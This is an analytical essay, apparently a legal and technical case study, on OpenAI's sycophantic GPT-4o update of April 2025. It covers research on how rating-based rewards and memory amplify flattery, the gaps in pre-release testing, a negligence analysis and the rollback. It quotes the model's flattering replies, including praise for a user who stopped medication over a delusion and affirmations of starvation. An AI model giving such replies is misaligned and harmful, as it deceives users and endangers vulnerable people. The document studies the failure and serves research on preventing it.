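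This supports OpenAI's account in two respects. First, adding a reward for approval changed a production model's personality and lowered its score on another objective, while users responded favourably. Second, Han and colleagues noticed that their approval signal sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. OpenAI says its primary signal had restrained sycophancy in a similar way. But Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and a cheerful model that says goodbye too often is very different from one that endorses a delusion.

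Another Meta team, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), tried thumbs-up ratings while developing character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They concluded in *CharacterFlywheel* that models that predict these ratings were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and the team compared the resulting bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also often skipped the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so the predicted score favoured long answers over questions. The team kept the ratings only as one of the scores for ranking candidate answers, some of which became training examples. They did not publish a measurement of how much flattery resulted from using the predicted ratings directly as rewards, so their decision is better evidence of what careful engineers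 might do than of the size of the effect.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tested the mechanism more directly. It used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several replies from a separate model and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more replies increased sycophancy on those questions. On the other questions, the same procedure made the model more truthful. Optimising for human preferences can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, and a developer can find out which to expect by examining the reward model before training.

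The same paper conjectures that ratings favour agreement most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. Every thumbs rating in ChatGPT comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so thumbs data calls for particular caution if the conjecture is right. The researchers did not test it, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* contains a comparison that fits it. When real users on a public platform voted on answers to invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one more often than it was less validating, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points among crowdworkers playing users. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, it was −2.3 points, so annotators there slightly preferred less validation. The datasets differ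 in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Evidence against blaming preferences

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenge the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using the copies the developers had published after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. They conclude that developers' choices of earlier training data may deserve more of the blame than users' preferences.

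Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a very different result for OLMo 3, one of the same models. They asked it factual questions, told it that its correct answers were wrong, and counted how often it gave in. The rate rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after. Most of the increase came from pairs of answers in which a large model had written every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 learned to do the same. When the researchers swapped the labels on these pairs, so that training favoured the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

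The studies disagree partly because their tests differ. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful objections, and OLMo 3's figure rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that counting changed answers conflates how strongly a user's claim influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Post-training mostly changes the latter, so different questions can lead to different conclusions about the same training.

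None of this refutes OpenAI, because its claim was narrower than the one Yang and colleagues attack. OpenAI was explaining why one update was more sycophantic than the version before it, and its explanation can be true even if earlier training produced most of the tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula in which a biased reward has the largest effect when a model already writes both flattering and honest answers, and almost no effect when the model almost never flatters. Users were already complaining about flattery before the April update, so a reward for approval could have a large effect.

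*From Preference Data to Personalization* measured how quickly a small bias grew when training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Its researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI grader favour agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of the model with a grader that emphasised it and another with a grader that favoured its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two groups was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the emphasised group's rate was 39.88%. These results support gradual amplification but not a dramatic change of personality. Another 20 values, chosen at random, pushed the model in both directions. If the April update was as striking as its users found it, OpenAI probably applied a stronger push or started from a model more inclined to flatter.

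### What memory may have added

OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". Memory could do so by giving the model information about what a user believes and is proud of, and therefore more to agree with.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether a user's past conversations make models more sycophantic. They collected conversations from 38 people who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from those conversations. A short memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference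 for Llama 4 Scout or OpenAI's later GPT-5.1.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models it tested, including GPT-4o, when a matching profile of an invented user came directly before the question. The increase averaged 6.97 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the content of the profile mattered more than its presence.

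The way a system stores memories may also matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and found more sycophancy than when models simply reread the earlier conversation. A substantial part of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation. *PersistBench* (2026) found that switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in five models but left a failure rate of about 30%, so memory worsens a problem that exists without it.

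These results make it more likely than OpenAI suggested that memory had a broad effect, at least in models of that period. They do not show how much memory contributed in April 2025, because none of the experiments used the April update or ChatGPT's memory system from that time. They also suggest a practical problem with testing changes separately, since a team that tests a new reward signal on prompts without memories, while another team improves memory, will not see how the new model treats users about whom it has stored many memories.

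### Unforeseeable interaction or known bias

An interaction that nobody could have predicted would be a good excuse. A doctor who prescribes two safe medicines is unlucky if they react in a way unknown to science. But if each medicine is known to cause drowsiness, the doctor cannot blame an unforeseeable interaction when the patient falls asleep at the wheel, because increased drowsiness was predictable even though its exact degree may not have been.

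Published research had already shown that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was likely to push a model toward flattery. OpenAI may not have known how memory or fresher data would affect flattery, which is easier to excuse. But a company that adds a signal with a known bias has a reason to check the finished model for that bias, whatever else it has changed.

OpenAI could answer that the size of the effect was unpredictable, which is probably true. Training a model harder toward a reward does not always change its behavior smoothly. When Nie and colleagues pushed their twelfth model too hard toward one reward, its score on that reward jumped, while the length and intensity of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. They then treated unusually high reward scores as a warning. But uncertainty about the size of an effect is a reason to measure it in the combined model.

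Blank and colleagues' experiment is a reason to excuse developers who fail to predict sycophancy from their training data. The data in the experiment contained no overt examples of a model caving in to a user, and removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. OpenAI's engineers could likewise have read thousands of highly rated conversations without recognising what the model would learn from them. But asking the trained OLMo 3 some questions and disputing its answers clearly revealed the problem, and a developer can run that test without understanding where the tendency came from.

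A written rule against flattery does not remove the need for such a check. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model judged answers by the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those judgments still rewarded sycophancy. The researchers could see this because they had given sycophancy its own score within the reward, and they reduced the effect by penalizing that score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* similarly proposes subtracting a penalty when a reply endorses a false belief. In the worked example with w = 0.4, any penalty above 0.04 on the flattering reply would make the honest reply score higher again.

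It would be unfair to call OpenAI careless for not using a penalty for flattery, because both papers appeared after the April update and a penalized model may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Testing for sycophancy is less demanding. It requires running prompts in which the user is wrong or the work is poor on the old model, on a model with each proposed change, and on a model with all of them. OpenAI has said that it relied on its primary reward signal to restrain sycophancy, but it has not reported measuring whether the signal still did so once the changes were combined.

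## The tests before release and whether launching was negligent

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the April update before launch. The measured results were good, but none of the measurements tracked sycophancy, and some expert testers were uneasy. The case for negligence is that OpenAI had no release test for a fault its own rules prohibited, and that it launched the model without finding out what was bothering its testers. The evidence is stronger on the missing test than on the refusal to delay.

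### What each check found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI A/B tested a handful of candidate versions of GPT-4o on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from a version that employees came to call HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. Return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update and had championed such metrics since 2023.

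Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also did a hands-on check of HH. A member of that team told the reporters that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

In its longer post, OpenAI described the results of most of the checks, though it gave no scores.

| Check | Result for the April update | Could a bad result stop the launch? |
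|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | HH was among the best-scoring candidates | Yes |
| Offline evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good | OpenAI has not said |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | Not published | Mostly no; OpenAI used them to track progress |
| Hands-on check | Some testers said the model felt slightly off | Only if the people deciding chose to heed it |
| A/B test | Users liked the model and reportedly returned more often | Only if the people deciding chose to heed it |
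| Sycophancy test | None existed | No |

OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a chatbot's habit of echoing its user, but this work was not yet part of the release process. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) points out that tests for catastrophic risks could block a launch, unlike impressions of a model's personality.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had just added users' thumbs ratings to the model's training and also compared those ratings in A/B tests. If the ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will flatter more and also score better in a test that counts them. Choosing among several candidates adds to the problem, since the one users like best is likely to be among the more flattering.

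The trial was probably also too small to reveal rare harms. OpenAI has not said how many people took part. Suppose 100,000 people used the new version for a week and it seriously harmed one user in a million. Probably no one in the trial would have been seriously harmed, but the same rate among 500 million users would mean serious harm to 500 people.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's strictest release rules did not cover this kind of update. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised on 15 April, nine days before the rollout, deals with capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. An incremental update falls under it only if the model's capabilities jump unexpectedly, so a more agreeable GPT-4o would not normally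 qualify.

The revision also dropped persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the revised framework did not even include persuasion as a subject for further research. Georgetown Law lists the change among several events that worried safety experts that spring, along with a Financial Times report of 10 April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing.

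These events make OpenAI look careless, but their connection to the April update is weak. OpenAI's examples of persuasion risks were political campaigning and covert influence operations. Nobody has shown that the older framework would have led OpenAI to test a personality update for flattery, or that the reported cuts affected the review of that update.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks by means other than the framework, "including via our Model Spec". It was therefore relying more on the Model Spec for safety at a time when no release test enforced the Spec's rule against sycophancy.

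### Two accounts of the testers' warning

OpenAI and some of its employees describe the hands-on check differently. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be accurate. Testers may have discussed sycophancy among themselves while sending the people in charge a vaguer complaint about tone. The channel may also have dealt with GPT-4o in general, since OpenAI says the company had discussed the model's sycophancy risks for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not date the channel, but they mention it after the hands-on check and before the launch in their account, which suggests that it came before the release.

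Both accounts may also be unreliable. OpenAI wrote its account within a week and could consult its own records, but it had a reason to present the warning as vague. The three employees spoke months later, when everyone knew what the warning had been about. They are unlikely to be wrong that the Slack channel existed, but they could easily misremember when it started or how alarmed its members were. A court with access to the timestamped Slack messages could settle the matter quickly.

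Some retellings describe a stronger warning than the reporting supports. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that Model Behavior "warned against the release". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team thought HH felt off, but not that it asked OpenAI to hold the update back, and testers can find fault with a model they still expect to ship.

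One part of the verdict depends heavily on what the people who approved the launch knew. If they heard only that the tone seemed wrong, they set aside an unexplained doubt. If they knew that the team suspected sycophancy, they released a model with a suspected defect that the Model Spec prohibited by name. That would be hard to call a reasonable error unless they had a good reason to think the team was mistaken.

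The people in charge may also never have seen the channel. In that case, some of the criticism of their judgment should shift to the company's internal communication. This would help OpenAI little in court, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. OpenAI admits that it lacked a sycophancy test, and the dispute doesn't change that.

### The missing test

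OpenAI had several reasons to have a sycophancy test ready by April. Its rules prohibited the behaviour, and it was already collecting prompts to test compliance with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy evaluations had begun but was not finished. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two sets of sycophancy tests that anyone can download.

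A basic test would also have taken little work. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reports that an individual developer, Tim Duffy, had already created one, syco-bench. OpenAI later built a far broader test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), with 596 prompts that cover every section of the Model Spec. AI models helped write the prompts, at least one researcher reviewed each one, and another model grades the answers from 1 to 7.

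Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". But he also asked what those tests would have shown, which is the best question in OpenAI's defence.

Sycophancy tests might have shown very little. A model could do well on Anthropic's 2022 questions, which tested agreement with a user's opinions, and still praise a terrible business plan. Williams and colleagues had found that standard sycophancy tests barely detected some manipulative models. A broad test suite can also miss a particular fault. Guo and Wolfe's 596 prompts cover 225 points in the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three prompts for each.

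A sycophancy test also has to avoid penalising kindness. OpenAI's Model Spec at the time included an example of a user who feels like a failure and is considering suicide. The approved reply tells the user that feeling overwhelmed is "completely understandable" and encourages them to seek help. A test that penalised all validation would have marked this reply down.

*FIGS* (2026) shows how a test can distinguish giving in to pressure from responding to evidence. In one of its examples, a user is angry with a colleague over a missed deadline, and the model says that the delay does not prove bad intent. If the user merely insists that the model take their side, the model should sympathise but keep its view. If the user produces a message in which the colleague admits to sabotaging the work, the model should change its mind. The test therefore has to judge agreement by whether the user gave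 the model a reason for it. OpenAI could not have used this method in April 2025 because it appeared more than a year later.

These difficulties are a better excuse for a poor test than for no test. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same prompts, such as bad poems and foolish plans, and checked whether the new one praised them more, without deciding exactly how much warmth is too much. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a user who jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal and got a reply from ChatGPT that the idea "has potential". Nobody could have known beforehand that the update would produce such crude flattery, but a simple test is useful mainly because it catches crude failures.

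OpenAI can also argue that it followed industry custom. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the company's review process standard practice. Willison (2025) saw the reliance on hands-on checks as more evidence that the entire AI industry runs on "vibes". This argument from custom can succeed in English law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the *Bolam* rule, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts as proper.

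American courts generally treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. Judge Hand gave the classic statement of this view in 1932, in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most other operators did not supply them either. Hand still held the owners liable, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. OpenAI's position is slightly worse than the tug owners' because it had already recognised the need for a sycophancy test and started work on one. In OpenAI's favour, a sycophancy test might have missed the problem, whereas a radio plainly receives forecasts.

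### What a breach of the Model Spec proves

Some critics treat the breach of the Model Spec as proof of negligence in itself, because OpenAI published a rule against sycophancy and then shipped a model that broke it. OpenAI answers that the document describes a goal. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec "is not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly".

Later test results support that answer. When Guo and Wolfe ran their prompts on GPT-4o, it complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, against 82% for the comparable GPT-5 model. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and OpenAI had changed the Model Spec since it trained GPT-4o. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules and also found significant and consistent discrepancies. If every breach of these rules were negligent, releasing almost any chatbot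 would be negligent.

A strict reading would also give companies a reason to publish vague rules or none. The Model Spec is better evidence that OpenAI knew its models might flatter and had a reason to check.

### The decision to launch despite the warning

OpenAI said it had to choose between launching the update and withholding it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well.

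This reasoning overlooks the purpose of OpenAI's hands-on checks, which the company explained in the same post are there to catch problems "that automated evals or A/B tests might miss". When testers find such a problem, the other checks will look good. Good results on those checks are therefore a poor reason to dismiss the testers, unless the checks measure what worries the testers.

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) gives the best account of why careful people might still have launched. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to consider before release and that nearly all of them were favourable. Models often seem slightly strange, and it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them, or whether anything is. Engineers make progress by improving measurable scores, so they find it risky to overrule those scores on a feeling. Lambert found it impressive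 that such failures do not happen more often, given how little companies know about their own models.

Lambert also criticised OpenAI for taking a risk by training directly on user data without sufficient controls. The number of favourable signals offers limited reassurance, because several checks protect against a fault only if at least one of them can detect it.

The strength of the warning depends on how often testers complain about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose a careful manager would have put the chance of serious sycophancy at 10% before the hands-on check, and that testers complain about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would complain about 8 of the 10 bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones, so a complaint would raise the chance of a bad update to 8/26, or about 31%. If testers complained about half of all good updates, the chance would rise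 only to 8/53, or about 15%. The record of OpenAI's earlier hands-on checks would show which assumption is closer to the truth, but OpenAI has not published it.

Even a 15% chance seems high enough to justify asking questions. The people in charge could have delayed the launch without abandoning the update, asked the testers for the conversations that felt wrong, and had someone try similar prompts on the old version. The warning was vague, which is a reasonable excuse for not cancelling the launch but a poor one for not asking what the testers meant. Neither OpenAI nor the reporting mentions any such follow-up, although it may have taken place.

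OpenAI can also argue that it expected the update to be fairly subtle and that it could reverse a mistake quickly. The first argument is hard to reconcile with what the company knew. Testers had noticed a change in tone, users in the trial had reportedly come back more often, and Sam Altman announced on launch day that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".

The stronger argument for the launch is that it could be reversed. A company can replace a chatbot's model in about a day, which limits how many people a bad update can harm and justifies less testing than an irreversible decision would need. But a rollback does not undo what users have already done on the model's advice, such as stopping their medication. It also helps only if the company notices the problem. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time, so it relied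 largely on users to complain. Users whose delusions the chatbot had just confirmed may not have seen anything wrong.

### Applying Hand's formula

As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes, scholars dispute whether Hand's formula is the right definition of negligence, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figures. The calculation is still useful for finding out which facts matter most. All the numbers in it are assumptions:

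- The update reaches 500 million people, and OpenAI withdraws it after a week if it is badly sycophantic.
- During that week, a badly sycophantic version seriously harms one user in a million, or 500 people, at an average loss of $20,000 each. The total loss is $10 million.
- The chance that the update is badly sycophantic is 10% before the hands-on check and 30% after the testers' warning.
- Either precaution has a 50% chance of revealing the problem in time to stop the launch.

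A sycophancy evaluation would prevent an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.5 × $10 million, which is $500,000. If five people need four weeks to build it and each costs $10,000 a week, the burden is $200,000. Because the burden is less than the expected loss, leaving out the evaluation is negligent on these numbers.

Delaying the launch by a week to investigate the warning would prevent an expected loss of 0.30 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $1.5 million. The burden of a delay is mostly what users lose by waiting for a better model. If getting the update a week sooner is worth an average of one cent to each user, the delay costs $5 million and launching on time is reasonable, but at a tenth of a cent, the delay costs $500,000 and launching on time is negligent.

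| Precaution | Users seriously harmed in a week | Expected loss prevented | Burden | Is omitting it negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 1 in 1 million | $500,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Evaluation | 1 in 10 million | $50,000 | $200,000 | No |
| One-week delay | 1 in 1 million | $1.5 million | $5 million | No |
| One-week delay | 1 in 100,000 | $15 million | $5 million | Yes |

Whether omitting either precaution is negligent depends on how often the update would cause serious harm. If a one-week delay costs one cent per user and the other assumptions stay the same, omitting the evaluation is negligent when the update would seriously harm more than one user in 2.5 million. Refusing the delay is negligent only when that rate is above one in 300,000. Between those rates, a careful developer would build the evaluation but could reasonably launch on schedule.

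Assuming one victim per million users does not seem too high. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be 350,000 people out of 500 million. The assumed 500 victims would be one in 700 of that group. OpenAI did not have this figure in April, so it is useful only for checking whether the assumption is realistic. The assumed average loss of $20,000 may be too low. American regulators value a death at more than $10 million, so one expected death would more than double the total.

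Several assumptions could also be too harsh on OpenAI. The evaluation might have had much less than a 50% chance of catching the problem, for the reasons Adler's question suggests. At 20%, it would prevent an expected loss of $200,000, which would just cover its cost in one launch. But a company can reuse the test, and spreading the cost over a year's five major updates would reduce the burden to $40,000 per update. The test would then be worth building even with a 5% chance of working.

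The missing evaluation also made a delay more expensive. With a test ready to run, OpenAI might have checked the testers' suspicion in two days instead of a week. At one cent per user per week, a two-day delay would cost about $1.4 million, slightly less than the $1.5 million in expected harm. Investigating a warning costs more when a developer hasn't prepared a way to do it, and it would be odd to count that extra cost in the developer's favour.

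People who reject Posner's economic approach will object to adding up benefits this way. The $5 million burden is one cent's worth of convenience for each of 500 million people. On Weinrib's view, a plaintiff who suffered a breakdown could reply that slightly better answers for other people, however many, did not justify exposing the plaintiff to a serious risk. This objection strengthens the case for a delay. It makes little difference to the case for the evaluation, which passes the economic test even when all the convenience is counted.

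OpenAI's best defence against the whole calculation is that it thought flattery was annoying but did not expect it to injure anyone. If the rate of serious harm is close to zero, neither precaution does much for safety. Whether OpenAI was negligent then depends on whether its belief was reasonable after the March emails to Altman and the company's own research on emotional dependence. OpenAI could not have known the actual rate, but it was probably unreasonable to be so confident that flattery would not injure anyone.

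### What "the wrong call" concedes

OpenAI admitted that launching was "the wrong call", but this does not by itself concede negligence, since a doctor might say the same about a sensible treatment that failed. OpenAI came closer to conceding it elsewhere in the post, when it said that it should have "paid closer attention" to the testers. That criticises how it made the decision and not just the result. But it introduced this remark with "looking back", so it may have meant only that the testers' warning seems important now.

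OpenAI was more open about its tests, writing that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior" and that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been less robust than its process for the safety risks it already tracked. Both statements describe how the company had prepared before anything went wrong, and a plaintiff in an American court could generally quote them against it. A judge or jury would still have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have prepared better.

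The testers' warning makes OpenAI easier to blame for launching than if nobody there had noticed anything. A driver who hears the brakes grinding and keeps going has made a choice that others can ask them to explain. Without the noise, the driver may still be at fault, but for having skipped an inspection earlier. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies a similar distinction to AI developers. It says a developer who ignores signs of risk is arguably in a weaker position than a tugboat operator who never acquired the means of knowing about the danger.

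OpenAI had a warning to override only because it employed experts to look for problems. A company that did no hands-on checks would have no such record, and so could seem less blameworthy than one that looked and misjudged what it saw. Courts and critics should not treat it as less blameworthy. An AI developer that released a model to 500 million people without any expert testing would be negligent for that reason alone.

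How much blame OpenAI deserves for overriding its testers' doubts also depends on what the testers said. Ignoring a clear warning of a serious problem is worse than ignoring a vague sense that something is off. On OpenAI's account, the testers' remarks were closer to the second, and the failure was in not investigating them. But if the Slack channel existed before the launch and the people in charge had read it, they knew roughly what was wrong.

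### Testers, managers and the company

The expert testers deserve the least blame because they did their job, which was to notice when a model behaved strangely. If they suspected sycophancy and reported only a problem with tone, they should have been clearer, but a manager who receives a vague warning can ask for details.

The managers are harder to judge because the public does not know who approved the release. Turley oversaw the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say who made the final decision or what that person had read. That person had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions, in a company that had come to care a great deal about how often users returned. Lambert argues that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies do not think about engagement. Even if that is true, the product managers who decide what to launch may think about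 it.

Most of the fault seems to belong to OpenAI as an organisation. It added a training signal with a known bias and chose among candidate models partly by how much users liked them. It had not finished the one test that might have revealed the problem, and it apparently had no rule for what to do when expert testers' judgments conflicted with measurements. A manager who approved the launch under that process may have made an understandable mistake, while the executives responsible for the process had much longer to see its weaknesses. A plaintiff would not need to divide the blame among them, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work.

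## The four days in use, the rollback and OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI withdrew the April update within about five days of first releasing it, then published an unusually frank account of the failure. It did less well at spotting the problem on its own and at telling users how serious it was.

### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Friday's release notes listed better use of memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Altman's announcement on X was shorter. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) criticized both for giving no useful detail.

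On the same Friday, a user on X wrote that GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) quotes his reply, "yeah it glazes too much". "Glazing" is slang for lavish praise.

It is unclear which version Altman meant. The word "lately" suggests that the user was complaining at least partly about the model already in use. If Altman meant the new version, OpenAI's chief executive knew on launch day that it flattered people, and the company left it unchanged for two more days. If he meant the old one, he knew that GPT-4o already had this fault when OpenAI updated it. In either case, he admitted the fault in a reply on X, but the release notes did not mention it.

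Examples of the model's flattery spread across social media over the weekend while OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw the update. Altman wrote that day that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised some fixes immediately and others during the week. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions.

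The rollback began on Monday night and took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes Altman's announcement on Tuesday 29 April that all free users had the older model back and that he hoped paying users would have it later that day. OpenAI published its short explanation that night and its longer one on Friday 2 May.

The first people to receive the update could have used it for about five days. Lambert puts the whole episode at about three and a half days. PC Gamer wrote that OpenAI rolled back the update 48 hours after release, but that is closer to the time OpenAI took to change the model's instructions.

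Reports also differ on which model OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed employees, name the March version. Their account is more convincing, because OpenAI said it had returned to the "previous" version, and its release notes list updates in January and March, both after the November version. If they are right, users went back to a model covered by Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates.

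### What the updated model wrote

Many of the best-known replies went to people who were testing or teasing the model, but one of the milder ones apparently did not. When a user remarked that a vase reminded him of a picture by the Czech photographer Josef Sudek, ChatGPT called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* The same article reports that when a user complained that ChatGPT had become too flattering, the model replied that noticing this showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most".

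Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, tested the model by asking, in misspelled and ungrammatical English, about his IQ. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model estimated 130 to 145 and added that comparing him to most people was almost an insult.

The model praised business plans just as freely. It said the "soggy cereal cafe", a user's joke, had potential. When it was given another joke, a proposal to sell excrement on a stick, it called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, VentureBeat (2025) reports. Someone with an ordinary bad plan and $30,000 in savings could have lost the money by following similar advice.

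Other replies would have been dangerous if the user had been sincere. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder wrote that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating the feeling. The model replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", as Bloomberg first reported. A test that checks only whether a model gives in to users on questions of fact would have missed this failure, because the user was asking for encouragement.

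The most widely discussed reply concerned a delusion. AISafetyMemes, an X account that is often critical of AI companies, posted a prompt from an imaginary user who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing the family was sending radio signals through the walls. The model answered "good for you", praised the user's courage and wrote, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." It endorsed both the belief and the decision to stop the medication, and did not suggest talking to a doctor.

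These users were pretending, but the model had no way to detect this, so its answers are still good evidence of what it might have written to somebody who really was starving or psychotic. OpenAI's own testers learn about a model in much the same way. But a plaintiff would have to prove that someone was harmed, and a pretended illness can't show that.

The screenshots also don't reliably show how often the model behaved this badly, because people post the most shocking answers and may leave out earlier messages that influenced those answers. Del Valle's *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* reports that an editor at The Verge repeated the medication prompt and got a measured answer. The editor may have tried it after OpenAI changed the instructions on Sunday night, or the model may have given different answers to the same prompt.

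Reports from people who were apparently sincere are fewer and harder to check. A Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat said a friend had asked ChatGPT for relationship help, and that it now told the friend every negative thought was correct and the couple should separate. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) mentions another Reddit user who announced that he was going to stop taking his medication and got the reply "I am so proud of you". The article does not say whether he meant it.

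### Changing the instructions before the model

OpenAI could change the system prompt on Sunday night because the prompt is text that the model reads at the start of each conversation, so a new version can take effect without retraining. A rollback replaces the model itself on all the computers that serve hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI said it spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

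OpenAI did not publish either version of the prompt, but a user known for tricking models into revealing their instructions had captured both. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the differences. The old prompt contained instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one had instructions to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

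The comparison seemed to explain the whole problem. On Monday, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs model behaviour at OpenAI, had written that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". Willison at first concluded that the line about vibes was to blame. OpenAI later confirmed that it was not, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. For a few days, outsiders had relied on an OpenAI employee's hint that pointed to the wrong cause.

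The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, to explain why new instructions could not undo what the model had learned in training. One user quoted by VentureBeat had already found that the updated model ignored custom instructions, which are users' standing requests to the model. Joanne Jang, the head of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, told Reddit users just after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt to teach a model something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully.

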